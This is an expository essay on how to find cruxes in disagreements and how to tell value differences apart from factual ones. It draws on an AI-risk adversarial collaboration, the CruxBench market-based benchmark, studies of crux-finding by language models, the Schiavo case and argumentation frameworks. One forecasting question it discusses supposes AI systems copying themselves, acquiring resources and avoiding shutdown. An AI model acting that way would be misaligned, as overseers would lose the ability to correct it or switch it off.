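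People can also read the same evidence in opposite ways. Suppose two residents are unsure whether their city should keep a needle exchange. Both think there is a 50% chance that the number of people using it has gone up. One would take a rise as a sign that the exchange is reaching people who need it, and the other as a sign that it encourages drug use. The first would put the probability that the city should keep it at 0.9 if the number has risen and 0.2 if it hasn't, and the second would do the reverse. Both start at 0.55, so they agree. Learning whether the number has risen is worth about 0.40 bits to each of them, more than the answer about bullying is worth to either parent, and it leaves them 0.7 apart.

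The residents had disagreed all along about what the number meant. They might be able to settle this by answering a further question, such as whether the new users had injected drugs before. But if they interpret every answer in opposite ways, more shared evidence won't help.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues applied both measures to a real dispute. In April and May 2023, they brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The other eleven were concerned about AI, and many of them studied AI safety. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

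It lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views before proposing cruxes. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. The participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

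The sceptics and the concerned participants barely converged. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that movement had little to do with the project, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave political and public reactions to AI as the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups converged so little, because each could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well.

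The strongest crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues work through one pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

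| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers make the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of the finding is about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by their chances gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35%, which is the institute's headline figure of about 5%. The institute puts the narrowing at 1.2 points, apparently because it applied that percentage to the original gap. The expected narrowing comes from Blake's view that the finding is less likely than Yael thinks. Using Yael's estimate alone, we wouldn't expect the gap to narrow.

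Many commonly debated questions scored lower. Six had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release. Some of these questions may have scored zero because of their wording. For example, both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources, but a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of this had no value for the median member of either group. Several participants thought such examples would be too easy to produce.

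Other questions would be expected to push the groups further apart. The most divisive was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, and if they didn't, it would rise to about 32%. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change either way. The sceptics thought there was only a 3% chance that the researchers would say this, compared with 20% among the concerned. If the sceptics were right, the concerned group would probably end up more worried and the gap would grow.

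For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning safety researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. The rest of the two groups' top five questions didn't overlap. A debater could therefore find an excellent crux for one group that would barely change the other group's views.

The institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, since otherwise they would already disagree less. That seems too strong, because the parents in the bullying dispute are far apart even though one answer would bring them together. They also disagree strongly about what that answer is. In the AI project, the groups disagreed about what METR would find, with medians of 1% and 25%, but the findings would not have changed their minds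 enough. Even if testers found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise only to 1%.

The dispute is about what will happen, so the low gap reduction doesn't show that the groups differ in their values. A factual disagreement with many small causes could produce the same result. The groups did have different general expectations. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. The groups were closer on the probability of a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which the median sceptic put at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%.

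All of these scores rely on people predicting their own changes of mind. The researchers also used participants' other answers to infer what they would believe if an event didn't happen. Someone who says a finding would take her from 0.1% to 1% may react quite differently when she reads about it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend checking these predictions as such questions are answered.

In their own study, they looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking which events would change their view of the risk, and writing 75 questions based on the answers. Eight forecasters then rated a selection of these alongside popular questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions about events by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Across all dates, the best new question was worth 6.3% of the maximum, compared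 with 0.3% for the best popular one. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only eight forecasters, but people can evidently find much better questions by looking for them, though even the best leave most of the uncertainty in place. The study measured value of information, so it doesn't show whether the new questions would bring opponents closer to agreement.

The institute's researchers described the collaboration in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The small shift in beliefs they found may not be typical of adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

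### Scoring questions by the market

CruxBench measures what people believe using prices on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, instead of asking people to predict their own reactions. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 30 cents, bettors collectively give the event roughly a 30% chance.

The test, released in September 2026, works like this:

1. The researchers chose 293 market questions that already had answers, and picked a 30-day period for each.
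2. Eight language models read the same news articles from before that period, up to ten per question. Each then proposed a yes-or-no question that events during the period would answer and that would help to predict the market question.
3. A separate model decided whether each proposed question had a clear answer, what it was and when it became known. Human checkers agreed with it 92.6% of the time.
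4. The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after.

The formula for value of information needs the credences that would follow from both answers, but only one answer ever happens. Dai and colleagues therefore score the size of the change that did happen. If the price moves from p to p′, the score in bits is:

p′ log₂ (p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂ ((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

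A price move from 30% to 50% scores about 0.13 bits. One score is weak evidence of a single question's value, because the other answer might have moved the price by a different amount. But the average score over many questions estimates the value of information if the market's credences are accurate and the answers caused the price changes.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, the score for moving a probability from 50% to between 57% and 58%. Picking moments at random scored 0.007, and picking the largest price change in hindsight scored 0.129. More capable models tended to propose better questions, with a correlation of 0.90 between their scores and a general index of ability. When other models received Claude's questions with the answers, their average squared forecasting error fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

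Small differences in a question's wording could change its score a lot. One market question was whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. Claude asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether they would both arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. Prosecutors brought charges four days later, after traders had already reacted to the arrests, so DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

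CruxBench measures changes in a market price, which combines many people's opinions into one number, so it can't measure gap reduction. If an answer raised the optimists' and pessimists' estimates by the same amount, as in the dispute about the cost of uniforms, the price would move and the question would score well, but the two sides would be as far apart as before.

A question that has no clear answer scores zero. Dai and colleagues keep these zeros in the average because a model could otherwise do well by asking vague questions and having only its lucky ones count. This is a sensible rule for forecasting, but it also means a question of pure value always scores zero. Traders never learn whether preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, so there are no prices from before and after they learn the answer to compare.

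The moral verdict causes the same problem. People can't easily bet on whether a school district *should* require uniforms, because nobody could say who had won. So even a clear factual question, like the one about bullying, can't be scored as a crux for that verdict. It could only be scored by how much it moves a market on whether the district *will* require uniforms, which someone can check, but the district might require them for a non-moral reason, such as a supplier's discount.

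A model could get around this by generating a question about opinions. For example, "Will most philosophers in next year's survey say that the woman should break her promise?" has a checkable answer. It might be a crux for someone who trusts philosophers, much as the sceptics in the AI project would have listened to other superforecasters. But it replaces a question about promises with one about philosophers' opinions, and a friend who doesn't defer to philosophers would have no reason to change her mind.

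## How can a value difference be told from an undiscovered crux?

If every question people have tried scores zero, the dispute may have no crux, or people may not have thought of the right question yet. In *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, Adams (2005) raises this problem for Fogelin, who describes what a deep disagreement is but doesn't explain how people could know they are in one.

Adams thinks this matters because of Fogelin's advice. Fogelin says people who run out of reasons can still turn to persuasion, and he asks what would be so bad about using it from the start. He hardly describes what he means by persuasion, but Adams takes it to include appeals to fear, self-interest or empathy. This advice makes sense only for people who know that their disagreement is deep. Anyone else who followed it would be giving up on arguments that might have worked.

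Adams concludes that people can find out whether a dispute is deep only by continuing to argue as if they could settle it. To be certain, they would have to show that nothing they both accept could settle it, and even bitter opponents share a huge number of beliefs. Adams, who also works as a hospital ethicist, adds that nobody there has time to check all of these. A family deciding whether to put a patient on a ventilator can't examine everyone's system of beliefs first.

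People can't be certain that a dispute has no crux, but they rarely need to be. Each failed search for a crux makes it somewhat more likely that there isn't one. How much more likely depends on what else could have made the search fail.

### The Schiavo case

Adams's main example is the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman who suffered severe brain damage at 26 when her heart stopped. A feeding tube kept her alive for years. Her husband wanted doctors to remove it, and her parents fought him long and very publicly. Adams separates several disputes within the case.

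One dispute in the Schiavo case was about what she herself would have wanted. Her husband said she had told him that she wouldn't want artificial support in such a condition. Her parents said that she had never told anyone this, and that her Catholic upbringing would have inclined her against it. Both sides agreed that her wishes should count. They seem to have agreed on what would be good evidence of them, such as a written directive, but she hadn't left one. Adams compares this to the argument over who killed President Kennedy, where people know what kind of evidence would settle the question but can't get it. He doesn't think such a dispute is deep, although nobody is likely to resolve it.

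The two sides also disagreed about her condition, and they had no agreed way to find out who was right. Her husband and some of her doctors thought she was in a persistent vegetative state, with no awareness, while her parents thought she was minimally conscious. An autopsy found nothing inconsistent with a vegetative state, but her parents pointed out that the examiner had called her brain-injured, not brain-dead. Adams says this looks like a deep disagreement. But neuroscientists may one day develop a test that everyone accepts, and it is unclear whether Fogelin would call a dispute deep if the parties could still develop a way to settle it.

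The best candidate for a clash of principles was the dispute over whether removing a feeding tube is ever right. One side held that it always starves the patient and is always wrong, while the other held that it is sometimes an act of compassion that respects the patient's autonomy. Adams isn't sure that even this disagreement was deep, because both sides might accept that the patient's best interests should decide the matter. Fogelin could reply that this principle is useless if the two sides draw opposite conclusions from it. Adams answers that they would still need to know that none of their other shared beliefs could be more useful.

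Adams's claims about Schiavo's wishes are in tension with his claims about the tube. If someone thinks that removing a tube is always wrong, a signed directive asking for its removal shouldn't change their mind. This suggests a test for disputes in which nobody can obtain the facts, which is to ask each side what it would think if it had the missing evidence. If Schiavo's parents would have accepted a signed directive, her wishes were a crux for them. If not, the underlying disagreement was one of principle, and it was obscured by the argument about her wishes. The test isn't perfect, because people may say they would give way when they know they will never have to.

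### Many small reasons

A search for a crux can also fail because the parties' beliefs don't depend on any one thing. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ. For example, he thinks the existence of evil is evidence against God, but he would still be fairly sceptical for other reasons if someone convinced him that this argument failed. A believer might similarly keep her faith if she came to think that the argument worked.

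Two people can disagree entirely about facts and still have no crux. Suppose a woman is 90% confident that her city should build a tram line, and she has six separate reasons, such as less traffic and cleaner air. Her odds are 9 to 1, and each reason she lost would halve them. If she learned that the tram wouldn't reduce traffic, her confidence would fall only to 82%, so that reason isn't a crux, and neither is any of the others. But losing any four would lower her confidence to 36%, and losing all six would lower it to 12%.

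One can test for this by asking what she would think if her opponent turned out to be right about all the facts at once. If she would then oppose the tram, the two don't differ in their basic values, but if she would still support it, a value difference becomes more plausible. The participants in the eight-week project on AI risk may have been in a position like hers.

Lewis says the good philosophers he knows each offer the considerations that move them most, rather than looking for a single crux. They discuss these roughly in order of how much each person's view depends on them, and move on when a topic stops being productive. This seems a better way to search for the source of a disagreement when beliefs have many supports.

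Another forum post about the technique, *New post*, disputes that double cruxes are rare. It says that most disagreements have implicit ones, though they can be tricky to identify. If so, most people who fail to find a double crux have missed one that exists. Neither writer counted cases, so it is hard to know who is right. They may also have different disputes in mind, since two colleagues deciding what to do next probably have a double crux more often than a believer and an atheist do.

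### Disputes about words

The philosopher William James described some people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks around a tree while the squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. He goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone in the group agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, so no fact about them would settle the argument.

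In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers offers a test that doesn't require the parties to define their terms. They stop using the disputed word and look for a remaining disagreement that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something real. If they can't, it was probably about the word.

For example, two philosophers might disagree about whether people could have free will if earlier events determined everything they did. Chalmers would have them stop saying "free will" and see whether they still disagree. They might still disagree about whether people in such a world could deserve blame, in which case the dispute is real. Or they might agree about blame and everything else, in which case they were only using the words differently.

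Wee's policymaker and politician could do the same with "fair", calling equal opportunity for individuals "fairness 1" and making up for past harm to groups "fairness 2". If they still disagree about which of these a university should follow, their disagreement is not only about what "fair" means.

The test works less well on the most basic moral words. Suppose a follower of Kant and someone who judges acts by their consequences disagree about whether an act is right. If they give up the word "right", they can still argue about what people ought to do. If they give up "ought" and every other moral word, they may be unable to say what they disagree about, which is the same result the test gave for the squirrel. Chalmers thinks they lack the words because the concept they disagree about is too basic for them to explain in other terms, so he doesn't conclude that moral disputes are verbal. He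 warns that this explanation is rarely available. It wouldn't work for two people who disagreed about whether a vehicle was a car but agreed on everything else about it.

We need another way to separate the two cases, and Chalmers's account of verbal disputes helps. He says they are pointless in a distinctive way, since usually nothing depends on who is right. The two friends who disagree about the promise might struggle to state their disagreement without words like "should" and "outweigh", but one would still urge the woman to speak and the other would still urge her to keep quiet. Unless they had bet on the answer, the people watching the squirrel would act the same whoever was right.

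Chalmers calls disputes like the one between the Kantian and his opponent "bedrock disputes", meaning that nobody can put them in more basic terms. Such a dispute can still have a crux, so it isn't necessarily a bedrock value difference. For example, two people might disagree about whether mice are conscious only because they disagree about how mice behave. A study of mice could then bring them to agree, even though neither can explain consciousness in simpler terms.

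### Hostility

People who dislike each other may reject a good crux because of who proposed it. In *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, Almagro (2024) thinks this is why many political arguments are never resolved. In what he calls a deep conflict, each side believes a story in which it is good and the other side is to blame for its suffering. The two sides may sincerely disagree about the subject, but they also want to punish each other.

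Almagro imagines two philosophers, Royd and Amine, who disagree about whether Wittgenstein's later work broke with his early work. They have different standards for what would count as a break, so their disagreement is deep in the usual sense. But they also belong to rival groups in their department. Amine thinks Royd's group has been getting his group's funding proposals rejected, and Royd thinks Amine's group is ruining philosophy. Almagro thinks that without this rivalry they might have learned something from each other, or even come to agree.

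Almagro argues that people in polarised societies often accept their side's story in the abstract but judge particular cases in ways that don't fit it, so the story isn't the standard they use. Almagro is replying to the objection that each side's story is just part of its view of the world, which would make a deep conflict only a nasty kind of deep disagreement.

To check whether hostility is causing a disagreement, one can describe a particular case without mentioning which group anyone belongs to, or let a person hear the opponent's argument from someone on their own side. If the disagreement mostly disappears, hostility was probably the cause. If two people who like and trust each other still disagree, as the two friends do, hostility is a poor explanation.

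Almagro also mentions Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church, and Derek Black, who gave up white nationalism, both after talking with close friends who disagreed with them. Almagro uses these cases to show that reasons can resolve deep disagreements, but the cases also suggest that it matters who offers the reasons. He doesn't measure how many political disputes are deep conflicts, and we can't infer that from two dramatic conversions.

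Distrust causes problems even without group rivalry. In the forum post *Musings on Double Crux*, Raemon says that people online often doubt each other's good faith too much to use the technique. Among people who met in person to practise it, some found that they hardly disagreed, and others that they had very different moral intuitions, often unconnected to any facts. One commenter had twice used the technique on a practical question and ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, where it didn't work even though both parties were utilitarians.

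### Poor searches

The searcher may also just be bad at finding cruxes. Reber and colleagues tested this in language models by having a model forecast the same event many times. They counted a factual question as a crux if the forecasts took different sides on it and the answer could have changed their conclusions. They compared three ways of finding such questions:

1. Ask a model in advance which questions the forecasts will disagree about.
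2. Take one finished forecast and pick out the cruxes in its reasoning.
3. Take many finished forecasts and compare them two at a time, looking for facts on which they take different sides.

The third method finds the disagreements that actually occurred, but it takes the most resources. Reber and colleagues wanted to know whether the other methods would find the same cruxes.

The forecasts covered 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts each, and 15 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, with about 30 each. The models made all the forecasts before anyone knew the results. For the basketball games, the model that predicted the cruxes had read the same scouting reports as the forecasting models.

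To compare two methods, the researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each, grouped the ones that asked about the same fact, and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both. They then shuffled the labels showing which method had produced each crux and counted again. The table compares the most resource-intensive method with each of the other two.

| | Groups with cruxes from both methods | After shuffling |
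|---|---|---|
| **Basketball** | | |
| Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Taken from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| **Metaculus** | | |
| Named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Taken from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes that models named in advance matched the real ones less often than chance in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus questions. This means that the two lists were mostly about different things, not that the models would have done better by guessing at random. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model listed whether free throws would be decisive, but one of the facts its forecasts differed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

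The predicted cruxes may just have been vaguer. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific ones, the gap between the real and shuffled figures for basketball shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the shuffled figure fell. The two lists still had no more in common.

The study has important limits. It counts every crux equally, so those the models missed may not have mattered much to the forecasts. The basketball results come mainly from a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, although three open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. A single program also determined which cruxes matched. Nobody knows whether the results carry over to moral disputes, where there is no probability to forecast.

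Still, the study suggests a better way to search than guessing the crux at the start. A debater could argue both sides of the friends' dispute many times, look for the points on which the arguments differ, and check whether new attempts still produce new questions. In the basketball data, the ninth forecast still added new cruxes, so nine forecasts weren't enough to find them all. On Metaculus, the number seemed to level off at about five.

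It would also help to know how often a searcher finds a crux when one exists. One could test this on disputes whose crux is already known, such as the one about bullying. The test would probably overestimate the success rate, since a crux that someone has already found is likely to be easier to find than one that everyone has missed.

### What failed searches prove

Suppose the chance that a dispute has no crux is p before anyone has looked. If there is a crux, each search has a chance d of finding it. If the searches are independent, then after n failures the chance that there is no crux is:

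p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)ⁿ]

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dispute has no crux, and that each search has a 30% chance of finding a crux if there is one. If there is a crux, ten independent searches will all miss it about 2.8% of the time. The probability that there is a crux and all ten searches miss it is therefore 0.8 × 0.028, or about 0.023. The probability that there is no crux, in which case every search fails, is 0.2. After ten failures, the probability that there is no crux is 0.2 / 0.223, or about 0.9.

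The strength of that evidence depends heavily on the searches being independent. Suppose the same model does every search, and it can't find half of all cruxes however often it looks, but has a 60% chance of finding any other crux in each search. If there is a crux, the first search has a 30% chance of finding it. After a few failures, the cruxes the model can find are nearly ruled out, but the failed searches are no evidence against the rest.

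| Failed searches | Independent, 30% chance each | Independent, 10% chance each | One model with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

However many times this model searches, the probability that there is no crux never rises above a third.

These numbers are invented, but models do seem to repeat themselves. For each basketball game, Reber and colleagues asked models to predict the cruxes, using five differently worded prompts. Two random halves of the answers had 4.4 times as much in common with each other as the predicted cruxes had with the real ones. Rewording the request is therefore not a new search.

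Using a different model to search for a crux may help less than one would hope. Dai and colleagues compared the questions that eight models proposed for the same forecasting problem. The average pair scored 0.75 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. Some similarity is unavoidable because the questions are about the same event. Very similar questions also often set different numerical thresholds, so one model might find a usable crux that another narrowly misses. But ten models failing to find a crux would still be weaker evidence that none exists than ten independent searches failing.

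Searches for a crux are more likely to be independent if people from both sides do some of them and if the searches use different methods. It also helps if some of the searchers have something to gain from finding one. Even then, some cruxes are hard for everyone to find, so failures to find one will never be completely independent.

The calculation also assumes that nobody identifies a false crux. One commenter on Raemon's post worried that people who disagree about values would do this. Two parents arguing about spanking might agree that it all depends on whether spanked children earn less as adults, although neither parent's view has much to do with earnings. Sabien's step of imagining the question settled each way should catch some of these false cruxes.

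The result also depends on the starting probability, p. If p were 0.6, as it might be for a moral dilemma whose author has fixed the facts, the probability in the model with the blind spot could rise to 0.75 instead of 1/3.

Even if a dispute very probably has no crux, the parties may not differ in their values. The woman who wants a tram may have no crux, and neither do the people arguing about the squirrel. To conclude that a dispute is about values, one also has to check that it doesn't depend on many facts together, by asking about all the facts at once, and that it isn't merely verbal, by dropping the disputed word. The two friends would still disagree after both tests.

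In a hospital, the family and the doctors may have time for only a few searches. If three independent searches failed, the probability that there is no crux would rise from 0.2 to about 0.42, under the same starting assumptions as before. They would then have to decide what to do while it was still more likely than not that they had missed a crux.

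## Is "we differ on basic values" an informative result?

Suppose an AI debater searches thoroughly for a crux in the two friends' dispute and then gives a bedrock report, saying that they have no crux and that one gives more weight to preventing harm while the other gives more weight to promises. The report gives neither friend a reason to favour a different answer, but they may have learned what kind of dispute they are having. If each had suspected the other of missing a fact or not caring about the person at risk, they now know that this isn't the problem.

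The sociologist Max Weber made a similar distinction in a 1917 essay that appears in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. He thought that discussing values could show people what "really and not merely allegedly" separates them, but not whose values are right. He expected this to be useful because people are often wrong about their opponents' values and even their own. He also warned that understanding an opponent may not lead to agreement, and may just make it clearer why the two can't agree.

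### When is a bedrock report worth having?

A bedrock report is worth having if it wasn't a foregone conclusion, could have been false, and would change what somebody does.

A debater's report that a dispute comes down to a value difference tells the listener nothing if the debater would have given it either way. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a dispute comes down to a value difference. One debater reports a value difference in 90% of the disputes that have one and in 10% of those that don't. If it reports one here, the listener's estimate should rise from 20% to 69%. On average, its verdict provides about 0.36 bits of information. Another debater is just as good at spotting real value differences but also reports one in 60% of the disputes that have none. Its report should raise the listener's estimate only to 27%, and its verdict provides about 0.05 bits on average.

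Claims about value differences can be false. In *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, Chambers, Baron and Inman (2006) asked 199 students with strong views on abortion how much they favoured women's reproductive freedom, freedom from government interference, the value of human life, and a moral code about sex. The students also guessed how a typical opponent would answer. The two sides did differ, but both exaggerated the difference, especially on the values that mattered most to their own side. Pro-choice students underestimated how much their opponents cared about women's freedom, and pro-life students underestimated how much theirs cared about human life. Members of pro-choice advocacy groups, who presumably hear their opponents' arguments often, perceived even more disagreement about women's freedom than the pro-choice students did.

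Other studies have found similar mistakes. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, liberals and conservatives each assumed their own side was more sensitive to moral norms, although the two groups didn't reliably differ. Democrats and Republicans both value democratic principles, but *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* argues that members of each party may believe their opponents don't. A debater that repeated what partisans say about each other would therefore often name the wrong values.

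These studies mostly measure whether people care about something, not how much of it they would give up for something else. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of a debate about taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides may agree about what each policy would do and think that equality and enterprise are good, but they can still disagree because they rank the two differently. A survey asking whether they favour equality and enterprise might not detect that difference in ranking.

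A true and surprising report can still be useless if nobody would act differently after hearing it. If the friends learn that they differ on basic values, they could stop arguing about whether broken promises erode trust. The woman they are advising could stop collecting facts and ask herself how much her promise matters to her. In a policy dispute, a government could avoid paying for a study that wouldn't change anyone's mind, or the parties could start looking for a compromise.

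### The case against

A bedrock report can easily be true but too vague to be useful. Almost any political argument involves freedom and security somewhere, so a debater could say "you weigh freedom and security differently" without having understood the dispute. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared human debates on 60 topics from Chinese competitions with AI debates on the same topics. The human debates invoked an average of 4.9 values from a standard list of ten basic values, and the AI debates between 5.4 and 5.6. Then 120 judges from university debate teams rated the debates without knowing who had produced them. They thought GPT-5.4 expressed its values slightly more clearly than people did (6.01 against 5.77 out of 7), but they gave human debates the highest scores for focus. In direct comparisons, they picked the human debate as more focused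 74% of the time. Models can evidently mention plenty of values, so a debater shouldn't get much credit for doing so. A good report specifies which values divide the parties and how much of one each party would give up for the other.

A bedrock report may also discourage people from looking any further. If the debater has missed a crux, the parties may never find it, because they now believe there isn't one. A good report therefore describes how the debater searched and estimates how likely the search is to have missed a crux. It also lists any factual questions that could still change a party's verdict, since there can be such questions even when the parties differ on values. Weber thought that a proper discussion of values could even help research by giving researchers problems to investigate.

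Another worry is that the report flatters both sides by implying that they merely have different values, when either may have made a mistake. Weber's answer was to work out what people's values commit them to, including the side effects of acting on them. Some people will reconsider when they see the results, but Weber thought those who don't might be perfectly consistent. His example is a revolutionary who hears that a strike is bound to fail and may even hurt the workers. This doesn't refute him if he values the strike as an expression of his convictions. A good report sets out the consequences of each position so that each side can decide whether to accept them. It shouldn't present the midpoint between the two sides as the neutral answer, because Weber was right that science can't prove the middle way any more than it can prove the extremes.

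People may also become more hostile when told that their values differ. The political scientist Scott Clifford argues that disagreement about a value divides people more when they see the value as a moral one. In negotiation experiments, people reached worse deals when the issue was framed as a matter of values rather than interests. This is a good reason to say what the parties share as well as what divides them, particularly if they have been exaggerating their differences.

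The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer use "meta-consensus" to mean agreement about a disagreement, such as agreement that an opponent's values are legitimate. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), they argue that people can reach it while keeping their different values, and in *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007), they treat it as something good deliberation ought to produce. If both friends accept an accurate bedrock report, they have reached a small meta-consensus. But two people can also agree on a wrong account of their dispute, so their agreement doesn't show that the debater was right.

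### A law about bicycle helmets

Suppose a town is considering a law that would make adult cyclists wear helmets. We can measure the law's gain in welfare, *g*, in serious injuries prevented per year. The law would also commit one breach of autonomy, since it would take a choice away from adults. A thinks this breach is as bad as 5 serious injuries a year, and B thinks it is as bad as 15. So A supports the law if *g* is more than 5, and B supports it if *g* is more than 15.

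| Serious injuries prevented per year (*g*) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Opposes | Opposes |
| Between 5 and 15 | Supports | Opposes |
| More than 15 | Supports | Supports |

A and B have different values whatever *g* is, but they disagree about the law only while *g* is between 5 and 15. If both are sure that the law would prevent 10 injuries, they have no factual crux about injuries, but they probably aren't sure. Suppose both think that *g* is equally likely to be 2, 10 or 18. The average is 10, so for now A supports the law and B opposes it. Then a similar town tries the law and counts the injuries. If the law prevented 2 injuries there, A will change sides, and if it prevented 18, B will. The trial has a two-thirds chance of ending their dispute without changing how much either of them cares about autonomy.

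Gap reduction, as defined earlier, would be zero for this trial. A's credence that the law would prevent enough injuries to be worth it is 2/3, and B's is 1/3, so the gap is 1/3. After the trial, the gap will be 0 if the answer is 2 or 18 and 1 if it is 10, so the expected gap is still 1/3. The measure shows no improvement because it compares credences, while A and B are arguing about whether to pass the law. If someone has to decide, measuring how often A and B would end up recommending the same thing seems more useful.

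A report is more informative if it says how A and B weigh autonomy against injuries, not just that they disagree about the value of autonomy. For example, it could say: "You both want fewer injuries, and you both dislike forcing adults to wear helmets. A would accept the law if it prevented more than about 5 serious injuries a year, and B if it prevented more than about 15. Our best estimate is 10, but it could easily be 2 or 18, and we could find out by running a trial." Anyone could test this report by asking A and B about laws that would prevent 3, 8 or 20 injuries. If B supported the law at 8, the report would be wrong. People probably can't give exact weights, but even a rough range is enough to make predictions that can be tested this way.

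Suppose that C thinks the town may not make this choice for adults, no matter how many injuries the law would prevent. C gives the breach an infinite weight, so A and C disagree whenever *g* is above 5, with no upper limit. A trial could still end their dispute by showing that the law would prevent just 2 injuries, but only A would have changed sides. The size of *g* is therefore a crux for A but not for C.

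Psychologists call values like C's protected values, and some people who claim to have them change their answers when questioned. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. On average, 57% of the students said a given action was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The researchers then asked them to think of benefits that would make it acceptable. The students could do this in about half the cases, but they changed their original answers in only about 10% of all cases. In later experiments, people were less likely to claim a protected value when the violation was small or improbable. They were also willing to choose between two protected values, though they tended to think such conflicts didn't happen in reality.

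A debater could test C's claim in the same way, by asking about a law that applied to one dangerous road on one day a year and prevented a thousand serious injuries. If C accepted that law, the weight would be very high but not infinite, and some value of *g* could change C's mind about the original law. But a debater shouldn't assume that C is exaggerating, because the students stood by most of their claims when challenged.

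### Which arguments depend on the ranking?

In the dispute over helmets, one number determines who supports the law. Many moral disputes involve several arguments that bear on each other, and it isn't obvious which of them depend on a difference in values. Bench-Capon developed value-based argumentation frameworks to work this out. He built on the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's argumentation frameworks, which consist of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Bench-Capon's version works as follows:

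1. List the arguments and note which ones attack which.
2. Label each argument with the value that it promotes or defends.
3. Choose a ranking of the values. Bench-Capon calls each possible ranking an audience.
4. Cross out the attacks that fail for this audience. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value of its target above the value of the attacker. It succeeds if the audience ranks the attacker's value higher, or if both arguments have the same value.
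5. Accept every argument that faces no remaining attack. Discard the arguments that these defeat, along with any attacks that the discarded arguments were making. Repeat until there is nothing left to sort.
6. Start again from step 3 with a different ranking.

This gives a single answer for each ranking as long as no arguments with the same value attack each other in a circle. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it survives under every ranking and subjectively acceptable if it survives only under some. "Objectively" here means only that every audience accepts the argument, not that it is true.

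His example comes from the legal scholars Coleman and Christie. Hal is diabetic and loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he runs to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation? There are four arguments to begin with:

- **Necessity** (life): people may use someone else's property to save their own lives.
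- **Ownership** (property): it is wrong to infringe someone's property rights. This attacks necessity.
- **Compensation** (property): if Hal compensates Carla, he hasn't infringed her rights. This attacks ownership.
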